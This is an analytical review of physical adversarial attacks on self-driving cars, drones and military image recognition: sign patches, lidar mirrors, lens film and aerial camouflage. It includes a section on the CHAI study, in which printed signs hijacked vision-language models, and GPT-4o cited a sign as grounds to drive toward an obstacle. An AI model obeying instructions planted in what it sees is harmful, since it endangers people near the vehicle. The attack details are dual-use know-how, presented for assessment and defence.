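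They drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two. Both of those involved the stop-sign function of the car that displayed both stop and speed-limit signs. That car's speed-limit function withstood every attack. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between research models.

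The original transfer rates also did not predict which attack would work. The attack in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia and Lu, 2022) had the highest rate, 89.8%, and had worked on one unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in the new test. One of the two successes came from an attack with a reported rate of 18.9%. An attacker would therefore have to try several patterns on the target model of car, but this would not be very difficult. Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each, and they had borrowed or rented the cars.

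Three runs are too few to show whether an attack works in any single combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs 12.5% of the time. The absence of any success across twenty-eight combinations is much stronger evidence that these attacks rarely transfer. However, this evidence comes from the researchers' own reconstructions of the attacks, because the original teams had not released their code.

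Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure is generous because it assumes that every car a brand sells behaves like the one model tested. It also counts the sales of five brands, though the researchers tested only four models and named five to conceal which ones. The test measured what appeared on the driver's display, not whether a car would brake.

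### What a car does after it has seen a sign

Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory in every trial, even after 60 seconds. Ordinary object tracking typically drops a missing object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, however long that took.

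This design makes sense for drivers, because a new speed limit applies from the sign onwards and the cars did not display it until they were halfway past. It also means that an attempt to hide a sign can fail if the car registers the sign even once, while an attacker showing the car a false sign needs only one detection to succeed.

Wang and colleagues put this into two formulas. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to register a sign, and let f₁ to fₘ be the attack's success rate in each stretch. Then:

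**chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ**

**chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)**

If an attack succeeds 50% of the time in each of five stretches, the attacker hides a real sign 3.1% of the time and plants a false one 96.9% of the time.

The researchers applied the formulas to film of printed signs. When the attacker knew the detector, the three hiding attacks had average frame-level success rates of 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5%. Allowing for memory reduced these to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. Against six other detectors, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. One method for planting false stop signs reached 87.6% against the detector it was built for and 64.2% against the others. A more sophisticated design raised another method's frame-level success by 22 percentage points, but raised the chance of planting the sign only from 98.2% to 100%. All these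 figures are calculations, since the tests on commercial cars covered only the hiding of real signs.

Memory cannot fully explain those test results. The one car without it withstood all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the only car that failed had it. Four cars are too few to separate memory from other causes. The simplest alternative explanation is that the patterns were poorly matched to the software in the other cars.

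The low test speed may also have made the signs harder to hide from the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If an attack works in 90% of one-second stretches, its chance of hiding the sign under the first formula is about 9% at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. A pattern that failed on the car park roof could therefore do better on a road.

An attack that changes one sign into another, as McAfee's did, also depends on whether the car keeps its first reading of a sign or replaces it with later ones. If later readings replace earlier ones, the last reading before the car passes a speed-limit sign decides which limit the car displays. If the car keeps the first reading, the attack has to work from further away. Wang and colleagues left this question to future work.

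### How many frames an attack has to win

Suppose a sign is visible for 60 metres to a car travelling at 13.4 metres per second (30 mph), and the car's software processes 10 frames a second. The car reaches the sign in about 4.5 seconds and captures about 45 frames. If the attack hides the sign in each frame with probability 0.9, and the frames are independent, the chance that it hides the sign in all of them is:

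**0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 0.009, or 0.9%**

If the probability of success is 0.99 per frame, the chance of succeeding in all 45 frames is 0.99⁴⁵, or about 64%. A small difference in the per-frame success rate can therefore turn an attack that almost never works into one that usually does.

The last 15 metres or so before a stop sign do not count, because the car can no longer stop in time. That leaves about 34 frames, and if the attack has a 0.9 chance of fooling each one, the chance that it fools all of them rises to about 3%.

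The calculation also assumes that a single clear frame is enough for the car to register the sign. With a 0.9 chance of missing the sign in each frame, a car that took a majority vote, as Eykholt's team expected, would almost always miss it. A car that waited for four detections in a row, a setting Wang and colleagues used for some of their simulated trackers, would have only about a 0.4% chance of registering the sign within the 45 frames. In the tests of sign memory, one second in view was enough for three of the cars, but the researchers did not try shorter times. An assessor cannot work out the result from the frame-level rate without knowing the system's rule for confirming a sign.

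The weakest assumption is that the frames are independent. The car moves only 1.3 metres between frames, and the light, the angle and the sign itself hardly change, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, where the attack succeeds or fails in all 45 frames together, the sign stays hidden on 90% of approaches instead of 0.9%. If the frames succeed or fail in blocks of one second, there are about 4.5 blocks, and the sign stays hidden on about 62% of approaches. Correlation lowers the attacker's chance of planting a false sign. If one frame is enough, a 10% success rate per frame plants a false sign on 99% of approaches when the frames are independent, but on only 10% when they all succeed or fail together.

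Correlation does not always help someone who wants to hide a sign. A pattern might fail at the same distance on every approach, such as in the five frames between about 27 and 20 metres from the sign. It would then hide the sign in 40 of 45 frames, a success rate of 89%, but a car that needed only one clear frame would register the sign every time. Of two attacks with almost the same frame-level success rate, one can therefore hide a sign on nearly every approach and the other on none, so a test should measure success over whole approaches.

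The same problem affects the 2023 simulation, which deleted detections independently within each distance band. With a detection rate of 90.4%, the chance of missing any given six frames in a row is less than one in a million, so a tracker that needs six misses before it deletes a sign will almost never do so. On a real road, glare or an awkward angle could make the detector miss every frame for half a second. The simulation may therefore have underestimated the earlier attacks.

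### Attacks from late 2025

Researchers have continued to design new sign attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) builds on text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, and cites the test on four commercial cars. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) uses patches on the edges of signs. Before using either paper as evidence about cars on sale, an assessor should check whether its results come from production cars, and from how many models. Researchers use the phrase "traffic sign recognition system" both for equipment in a car and for a detector running on a computer, so the phrase alone does not show which was tested. Jia and Lu's summary, for example, describes a system based on YOLO v5.

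## Other ways to mislead a vehicle: road markings, range sensors and written commands

A car that reads every road sign correctly can still go wrong, because it steers by lane markings and brakes according to estimated distances, and an attacker can interfere with both. Some experimental designs also use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text or decisions, to choose what the car does next. Such a model can read a sign correctly and still choose the wrong action, because it may treat the words as a command. Some of these attacks work from the roadside, while others require contact with the sensor.

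### Lane markings

Lane-keeping software detects painted lines in camera images and steers the car between them. In March 2019, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, published tests of this function in Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the team first judged that the lane recognition had "good robustness", presumably because Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly hidden lines. But software that recognises incomplete lines may also mistake other marks for lines. By placing three small stickers on the road, the team made Autopilot steer into the oncoming lane.

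This attack had a system-level effect on a commercially available car, which few of the sign attacks achieved. The attacker has to visit the road beforehand but can be far away when the car arrives.

Preparing the attack took much more access. The team's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, describes using root privilege, which gives full control of the software on the Autopilot computer. The team used an optimisation algorithm to design adversarial examples for lane recognition and the automatic wipers. It also took remote control of the steering, which is a separate finding. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot*, which identifies the car as a Model S 75, conflates the two findings by attributing the swerve to a firmware vulnerability that let outsiders take over the steering. An assessor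 should treat them separately, because a software update can close a route into the computer without changing how the car interprets stickers on the road.

Tesla replied that the researchers had altered the car's surroundings, for example by placing tape on the road. The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground* adds that Tesla, in its statement, left it to the driver to step in when Autopilot gets something wrong. That is a fair description of driver assistance, but a driverless car has nobody to step in, and even a driver may have very little time. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so at 30 mph and 5 degrees off course it crosses the line in about 0.7 seconds.

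Sign memory may have protected several cars in the sign tests, but it is unlikely to help much with lanes, because a car has to find the lane again as each new stretch of road comes into view. Still, one demonstration on one software version shows only that the failure was possible, not how often it would happen, and it is weak evidence about the Teslas on sale today.

### Projected light and repeated patterns

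An attacker who cannot put anything on an object may be able to shine light on it or into the camera. The light leaves nothing behind once it is switched off, but daylight can wash it out, and it needs a clear line to its target. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes lasers that create misleading patterns in a camera's picture. Earlier versions of these attacks needed constant adjustment, which made them hard to use in real time.

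Projected patterns can also distort distance. Some vehicles and robots estimate distance with a stereo camera, which is a pair of cameras mounted a short way apart. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two pictures, and a distant one in almost the same position. The software finds the same point in both pictures, measures the shift between them and calculates:

**distance = focal length × gap between the cameras ÷ shift**

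With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.3 metres between the cameras, a shift of 30 pixels means the object is 10 metres away. But if the object has identical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software can match a stripe in one picture with its neighbour in the other. The measured shift then becomes 40 or 20 pixels, and the object appears to be 7.5 or 15 metres away. *DepthVanish* (2025) states the general rule that, on a repeating pattern, the true shift and the true shift plus any whole number of repeats fit almost equally well.

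The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) reported that this weakness affected every kind of stereo system its researchers tried, including several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Sara Rampazzi led the work with two universities in Japan. In a driving scenario, her team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The following car's perception system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

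That result links a false distance to a vehicle's likely behaviour, but the university does not report success rates or how often a car actually braked. The attacker must project onto the object ahead or put a pattern on it, but need not touch the car under attack. Making the object seem nearer could cause a needless emergency stop with traffic close behind, while making it seem further away could delay braking, which is worse for whoever is in front.

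Repetition alone does not defeat every stereo system. *DepthVanish* tested a patch with a simply repeated pattern 7 metres from the camera, and the system estimated its distance as 7.1 metres. The patch had an effect only after further optimisation. The University of Florida team, by contrast, found that a small, well-placed pattern could be enough. Both results can be true because the matching software and the patterns differ, but an assessor cannot assume that either result applies to another camera. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regular structures can cause the same error with no attacker present, so ordinary road testing might reveal it.

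*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) used a pattern covering a whole car, designed to make the car's outline merge into the background in the distance map. Its system tests ran on Baidu's Apollo, with the patterned car ahead of the self-driving one. Apollo normally slows down behind a car and changes lane to avoid it, but may do neither if the car is missing from the distance map. The attacker has to drive or park the patterned car in the right place, so the attack is conspicuous and easy to trace to a vehicle.

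### False returns in lidar and radar

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. The distance is the speed of light multiplied by the delay, divided by two because the pulse travels out and back. An echo after 200 nanoseconds comes from an object about 30 metres away. The sensor repeats this in many directions to build a cloud of points, which a detector uses to identify cars and people.

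An attacker can add false points to a lidar scan by sending laser pulses into the sensor. If a false pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the real one left, the sensor may record an object at 15 metres where the road is empty. False light can also displace or mask a real echo. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023), in *You Can’t See Me*, studied physical attacks that remove real obstacles from a lidar's view. Hiding an obstacle is potentially more dangerous than inventing one because the car may not brake.

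Spoofing a lidar is difficult because the attacker has to time the false pulses precisely and keep light on a small sensor in a moving car. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves a false point by 1.5 metres. A convincing false echo is harder to produce if the lidar varies the timing of its pulses or gives each one a recognisable signature, so a successful attack on an older lidar is poor evidence about a newer one. Speed and range also matter, and *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, studies both. An assessor should ask for the sensor model, speed and distance in any claimed attack.

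Mirrors avoid the timing problem because the false echo comes from the sensor's own pulse. Suppose a pulse travels 10 metres to a mirror, bounces to a parked car 5 metres further on, and returns the same way. The lidar calculates positions as if light always travelled in a straight line, so it places the parked car 15 metres away in the direction of the mirror, where there may be only empty road. A mirror can also hide an object by deflecting the pulses that would have hit it. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) introduced both attacks as a cheap alternative to injecting pulses or making special objects.

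Their later study, presented in August 2026 and summarised in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), traced the false points through a complete vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The points passed from perception to planning and control and led to emergency braking. A small mirror costing less than $60 produced confident detections of a vehicle that was not there. The study also reports chains of collisions. The team tested a vehicle and also built its measurements into CARLA, a driving simulator, so an assessor should check which outcomes were simulated.

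The attacker needs access to the roadside but not to the car. *MirrorGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes an attacker who puts up one fixed mirror before the car arrives and uses no electronics. The mirror can reflect either the approaching car or a vehicle that the attacker has parked nearby. Using a parked vehicle lets the attacker choose the phantom's shape. But the reflection also depends on the approaching car's speed and path, which the attacker does not control.

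Reflective surfaces can cause other errors. *MirrorDrift* (2026) reviews work by Zhu and colleagues, in which highly reflective objects changed the measured distance and made a detector miss things. It also reviews work by Kobayashi and colleagues, in which reflective sheets removed echoes from the ground. The gaps resembled the shadows of solid objects, and the detector reported objects that did not exist. *MirrorDrift* itself uses moving mirrors to attack localisation, in which a vehicle works out its position by matching each lidar scan with earlier ones. A car that misjudges its position may steer wrongly even if it detects every object around it.

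Radar also times echoes, but it uses radio waves and measures how fast an object is approaching from the change in their frequency. A transmitter that imitates an echo can create a false object, and a reflector can redirect a real echo. Car radar uses wavelengths thousands of times longer than those of lidar, so a surface that misleads one may affect the other differently. The mirror results therefore do not establish how often similar attacks on radar would work.

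How a car responds to a false object depends on the rest of its software. *SoK* (2025), a survey that traces sensor attacks through the whole vehicle, describes a case of a physical object causing false lidar detections. If the software gives lidar the most weight when it combines sensor data, the car misjudges an object's position and may brake, accelerate or change lane, depending on the traffic. Attackers can also target several sensors together. Duke University's *WARNING* (2022) reported this for camera and lidar, and *SoK* (2026), a different survey, simulated it for infrared and lidar.

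### Film and scratches on the sensor itself

In the best paper of the August 2026 conference, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich covered cameras and lidars with a transparent film that bends light by a fixed angle. The picture stays clear, but everything in it appears in the wrong direction. A shift of 20 degrees, for example, moves an object 20 metres away about 7 metres to the side, the width of two traffic lanes.

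Researchers tested the film in simulation, in the laboratory and on a self-driving research vehicle. According to the abstract published by USENIX, shifts of 20 degrees seriously affected the camera's lane detection and the lidar's estimate of the vehicle's movement. The abstract describes veering into the opposite lane as a possible consequence of either error, so the evidence for failures in perception is stronger than the evidence for a dangerous manoeuvre.

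The film had little effect on the object detectors' confidence. A car seen through it still looks like a car, so a system that only checks for falling confidence would probably not detect the problem. This is the attack's main advantage over mud or paint on the lens, which causes an obvious fault that the vehicle can report.

*Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) notes that the attacker has to touch the car, but that the sensors are accessible from outside and owners seldom check them for tape. The attacker therefore needs brief contact with a parked vehicle, which is easier to get than access to its software but much harder to repeat across a city than putting a sticker on a road. An operator that inspects and cleans its sensors every day would also have more chances to find the film than a private owner.

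Damage to the lens can have a similar effect. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) examines scratches that change a camera's estimate of distance. Like the film, a scratch stays with the car and affects every scene, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the car will go. A scratch is also easier than the film to pass off as wear.

### Why reading text creates a new weakness

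The sign classifiers in earlier tests could choose only from a fixed list of labels. They had no label for a placard telling cars to ignore pedestrians, and the car's rules did not refer to one. A vision-language model can read such a placard, and its output may influence what the car does.

As *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) explains, one part of the model converts the camera's picture into an internal form, another converts the operator's written prompt into the same form, and a language model processes both together. Words in the scene can therefore affect the answer in much the same way as words in the prompt. This allows prompt injection through the camera, and the attacker does not have to make the model misread anything.

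Removing all text from the picture would make the model much less useful. Drivers have to obey some written instructions from strangers, such as a road worker's temporary sign, and a car on a public street has no list of people entitled to give them. Burbano and colleagues argue that the vehicle must instead judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and task.

### What the CHAI study tested

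CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI". Embodied AI is AI that controls a machine such as a car or drone. The team, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University, tested two general-purpose models on three tasks. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, whose weights are public.

- **Drone landing.** The model chose between two roofs, one empty and one crowded. The attacker put a sign on the crowded roof. The pictures came from a simulator.
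- **Driving decisions.** DriveLM, a research driving system, asked the model a series of questions about pictures from six cameras and then asked for an action, such as braking or turning. The researchers added signs digitally to photographs of real streets.
- **Aerial tracking.** CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, looked for a police car in simulated street scenes. The attacker put lettering on an ordinary car so that the model would identify it as the police car.

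The attack resembles the standard formulation of an adversarial example, except that the attacker searches over signs instead of pixel changes:

**choose the sign that makes f(p, picture + sign) = the attacker's answer for as many pictures as possible**

Here f is the model and p is the operator's prompt. A second language model proposed short phrases and learned from those that failed. A search program then adjusted the sign's colours. Burbano and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but they assume the attacker knows the operator's prompt and can query the same model in private. An outsider attacking a commercial car might have to guess both the prompt and the model.

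UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) gives success rates of up to 68.1% for drone landing, 81.8% for driving decisions and 95.5% for aerial tracking. The paper itself reports 72.8% for drone landing, and the highest tracking rate in its results is 92.5%, although its introduction also gives 95.5%. The results for pictures that the team had not used to design the signs are more useful, because a real attacker cannot know exactly what the camera will see.

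| Task | Model | Attacker's answer without a sign, new pictures | With a sign, new pictures | With a sign, pictures used in design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 52.2% | 66.4% |
| Driving decisions | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| Driving decisions | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% | 54.7% |
| Aerial tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
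| Aerial tracking | InternVL | 15.0% | 66.5% | 92.5% |

GPT-4o almost never gave the attacker's answer when there was no sign, so the signs clearly caused its errors. InternVL gave the attacker's driving answer for a third of the new pictures even without a sign, so it would drive poorly even when nobody was attacking it. The signs raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates to its better reading of text, which suggests that improving a model's reading could make this problem worse. A newer model might also be better at rejecting instructions from strangers, and tests of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, can't show which effect is stronger.

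The wording of the signs mattered more than their appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs succeeded 6.3% of the time with optimised colours but poorly chosen words, 25.5% with well-chosen words in plain colours, and 72.8% with both well-chosen words and optimised colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in examples from the driving task, so an attacker could choose a language that few people nearby understand.

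These percentages measure the model's answers to separate pictures, not manoeuvres. In one of two further tests, the team simulated a complete landing. The drone chose the safe roof in every run without the sign but flew to the unsafe one in 92% of runs with it. This is a system-level effect, though shown only in simulation.

The other test used a small robotic car in a university building. A second small vehicle blocked its way, so it should have stopped. GPT-4o chose to proceed 4.3% of the time without a sign, 87.8% with a printed sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with a sign beside it. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17.4% without a sign to 54.3% with one on the obstacle and 42.1% with one beside it. In one example, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe.

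UC Santa Cruz reports that the printed signs overrode the robot's navigation as it drove through the corridors. However, the percentages appear to come from photographs taken in different positions and lighting, so they are probably not collision rates. The comparison without an attack also had no sign. A harmless sign in the same place would have shown more directly how much of the effect came from the instruction. Still, poorly chosen words failed in the landing task, which suggests that much of the effect did come from the instruction.

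The attacker only has to put text where the vehicle's camera can read it, without touching the vehicle. Burbano and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a removable display and delete the message afterwards.

### How far this applies to vehicles in use

The CHAI study included no tests on production cars. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, asked the industry whether the attack would work on one. An unnamed source at a self-driving company replied in February 2026 that no vision-language model had yet been the sole controller of a production car. The reply does not rule out cars in which such a model passes recommendations to other software, and the risk in those cars depends on how that software uses them. Drones may be more exposed, since Burbano and colleagues note that several commercial drone controllers let operators use off-the-shelf models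 like those attacked in the study.

Mobileye told Ismail that the attack would matter only for a car that relied entirely on one such model for sensing and control. The company's own design uses several models and a separate check on each proposed manoeuvre. If a model proposes driving into a pedestrian whom radar or lidar has detected, the check should reject the plan. This is a good answer to the most dangerous CHAI example, but Mobileye has a commercial interest in the claim and did not report testing its design against these signs. The answer is less convincing for instructions that lead to a physically safe but wrong action, such as turning into an empty one-way street, because the other sensors may have no obstacle to detect.

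Mobileye also compares what a car detects with a shared map, and gives less weight to a new sign that other vehicles did not follow. That should help against a placard on a familiar road. But a genuine temporary sign is also new, and the first car to reach it can't check how other vehicles responded.

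## Attacks on military target recognition, data and decision aids

Armies use image models to search drone and satellite pictures for vehicles, aircraft and ships, because people do not have time to look at all the footage. Unlike self-driving cars, which meet deliberate interference only occasionally, these models always face an opponent, who decides what most of their targets look like. The opponent may also gain access to the models' training data, or write some of the text that a language model summarises for a commander.

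### Hiding a target, inventing one, or endangering something protected

An army may try to make the enemy's target recognition model miss its trucks, so that they survive, or report targets that do not exist, so that the enemy wastes missiles. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Russia painted outlines of submarines and aircraft on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. An attacker could also make a protected object, such as a school bus, look like a military target, so that the enemy commits an atrocity or stops trusting its own software.

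Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that green paint and the "Z" symbol of Russia's invasion would be obvious cues for a model detecting Russian vehicles. If a model relied heavily on the Z, Russian crews could remove it from a truck to avoid detection, and anyone could endanger a civilian truck by painting a Z on it.

Human review catches false detections much better than missed targets. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) describes a common arrangement in which software searches the footage and an operator confirms or rejects each detection. The operator can reject a painted outline or a bus, but never sees a truck that the software missed. Requiring a person to approve every strike therefore helps little against hidden targets.

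Review also has limits against false targets. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) point out that enough decoys can overwhelm the reviewers until the army has to ignore the system. The law of war also separates these aims, since it permits ruses but prohibits perfidy.

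### Patches against aerial detectors

Most published experiments try to hide objects from a detector. Adhikari's team, which included staff of the Dutch defence ministry, tested whether a patch covering a small part of an aircraft could hide the whole aircraft from YOLOv2, a detector that researchers had also attacked with altered stop signs. The team cut images from DOTA, a public collection of about 2,800 satellite and aerial images, into smaller pictures. They optimised each patch on 2,200 pictures containing aircraft and tested it on 850 others. The attacker knew the detector's weights.

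The team measured average precision, which combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct. They treated the detector's reports on unaltered pictures as the right answers, so the score without a patch is 100% by definition. Any covering makes an aircraft harder to recognise, so they also tested patches of random noise.

| Patch | Size relative to the box around the aircraft | Average precision with noise | Average precision with the optimised pattern |
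|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 4% of the area | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 1% of the area | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% of the area | 99.0% | 83.3% |

On an aircraft that fills a box 30 metres square, the large patch would be 6 metres square and the small one 3 metres square. With the detector set so that one in five detections was false, the large patch hid every aircraft. The small patch is better evidence that the optimisation matters, because noise of the same size had little effect. A less colourful version, which people might overlook more easily, was much less effective.

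Adhikari and colleagues added all the patches digitally and never put one on an aircraft. They expected a printed patch to have a similar effect because printed patterns had already hidden people from detectors. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, a 2022 paper on designing patches for real aircraft, noted that several earlier attacks on aerial detectors also lacked a physical test.

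*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares digital patches with printed ones on real cars. The printed roof patch measured 1.2 by 0.8 metres, and another design surrounded the car with strips 3.2 metres long. One camera was about 40 metres up a building, and another was on a drone at about 60 metres. The attacker again knew the weights of the detector, a YOLOv3 model trained on overhead views of cars.

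The physical results are ratios of the detector's average confidence with the patch to its average confidence without it. For roof patches, the ratio ranged from 0.197 to 0.343 in the street and from 0.208 to 0.746 in a car park. For the surrounding strips, it was 0.429 in one test and 0.748 in another. Woo and Lee credit these results to an earlier publication. The results closely resemble the reductions of 25% to 85% that *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) attributes to Du and colleagues, so an assessor should not count the two reports as independent confirmations.

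A lower confidence score does not always hide a car. Suppose a detector gives an ordinary car a score of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.4. A ratio of 0.343 lowers the score to 0.31 and hides the car, but a ratio of 0.746 lowers it only to 0.67, so the detector still reports the car.

In digital tests, the surrounding strips reduced the detector's confidence most, by 85.5% compared with 72.6% for the roof patch, but the roof patch did better when the designs were printed and tested outdoors. Whether simulating weather while optimising a patch helps the attacker depends on the measure. Woo and Lee conclude that it does not, because patches optimised this way reduced confidence less, but the same patches reduced average precision slightly more.

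Their controls also show that an attacker can do much of the damage without any optimisation. Average precision was 56.2% for unaltered cars, 20.0% with a random pattern on the roof and 6.0% with the optimised pattern, so the random pattern alone accounted for more than 70% of the fall.

### RAND's reasons for doubting laboratory results

Zhang and colleagues at RAND imagined US forces using cameras, radar and intercepted communications to find a valuable enemy asset. They concluded that attacks designed to hide such an asset pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies.

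In the camera test, a Jeep with printed patches drove through scrub and desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). Three detectors processed the film, and the attacker was assumed to know all their weights. Patches added digitally cut detection rates to nearly zero. At about 100 feet, the printed patches made the detectors report the Jeep as two objects instead of one. Above roughly that height, the camera could not capture the pattern clearly and the effect disappeared.

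Even the success at 100 feet might not have protected the Jeep, since two detection boxes on one vehicle still draw an operator's attention. But the test was rough. Zhang and colleagues give no detection rates for the printed patches. None of the detectors had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building.

Woo and Lee's results from 40 and 60 metres do not contradict this test, because height matters only through the detail that reaches the model:

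**pixels across the patch = patch width × pixels across the picture ÷ width of ground in view**

If a camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide and sees a strip of ground as wide as its own height, a patch 1.2 metres wide spans about 77 pixels from 30 metres, 38 from 60 metres and 2 from 1,000 metres. Two pixels can't hold a complicated pattern. A zoom lens restores the detail, so an assessor needs to know the camera as well as the height. Zhang and colleagues expect that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field at real surveillance distances, which rules out using one on a moving vehicle. A descending drone may also detect the vehicle before it is close enough to make out the pattern.

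They add that a patch that worked in 99% of frames would still fail about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. As with road signs, this estimate assumes that frames succeed or fail independently. If the result depends mainly on the camera's height, a patch may hide a vehicle throughout a low pass and fail throughout a high one.

The study's main findings also give the knowledge an attacker needs as a reason to doubt these attacks, but its own experiment gives that reason less support. The researchers attacked a simple classifier of tiny photographs. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 8% when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18% when the attacker had to guess its design and collect separate training data. Secrecy therefore preserved only 10 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers suspect that the attacker's substitute model closely resembled the target because the pictures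 were so uniform, and a real military model might be harder to imitate. The stronger reason for doubt is the difficulty of making a pattern that works on a computer also work on a vehicle seen by a distant camera.

Corner reflectors are metal shapes that send a radar pulse back towards its source. Simulated reflectors on vehicles reduced a radar detector's average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on pictures containing reflectors raised it back to 56%. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, so they may attract the attention the army wanted to avoid.

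Simple methods also did better than an optimised attack against software that identifies speakers from their voices. On recordings of Chinese speakers, the optimised attack reduced the software's accuracy from 82% to 70%, while added static reduced it to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The optimised attack was at a disadvantage because it was designed to fool transcription software, but the result still fits the argument of Gilmer and colleagues that an attacker will often find an easier route.

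Zhang and colleagues also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the attacks' inventors had picked favourable examples. They recommended that the Defense Department reproduce attacks itself. DARPA, the department's research agency, has funded work on robustness through its GARD and SABER programmes.

The study excluded decoys and attacks through computer networks. Its scenario used three kinds of sensor to watch one valuable asset from a distance, whereas a cheap attack drone sent against ordinary trucks flies close to its target and may carry only one camera.

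### The striped trucks

In the days before 1 June 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks painted in bold black-and-white or green-and-white patterns appeared on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks and described at least two designs, one of nearly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres. The photographs do not show how many trucks carry the paint or whether it protects them.

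The timing suggests a purpose, because Ukraine was increasing its drone attacks on Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. RFE/RL describes one of the drones, the US-made Hornet, which reportedly costs $6,000. The operator selects an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack, so one operator could supervise several drones at once.

Two experts have inferred from how image models learn that the paint could affect detection. De Cubber said that the patterns would certainly affect a detector if its training data did not include them. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the model's training pictures. His laboratory published his comments as *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), but neither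 expert reported testing the trucks against the software in Ukrainian drones.

Ukrainian officials have said little about the effect. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but declined to discuss specifics. In July, Infobae's Spanish version of an article from *The Economist* reported Brave1's claim that Ukraine was adapting faster. United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, as saying that the paint would not prevent strikes in any way. He gave no figures, and Ukrainian officials have good reason to play down any camouflage that works.

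As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of the striped paint's effect, and counts of destroyed trucks would not provide one. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian news article, cites a monitoring group that located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. A lower count in a later month could be due to the paint, fewer trucks on the roads or bad weather. Film of a burning striped truck would show only that the paint sometimes fails. A useful test would run the same detector on striped and plain trucks of the same type, from the same distances and angles, and compare how often it missed each.

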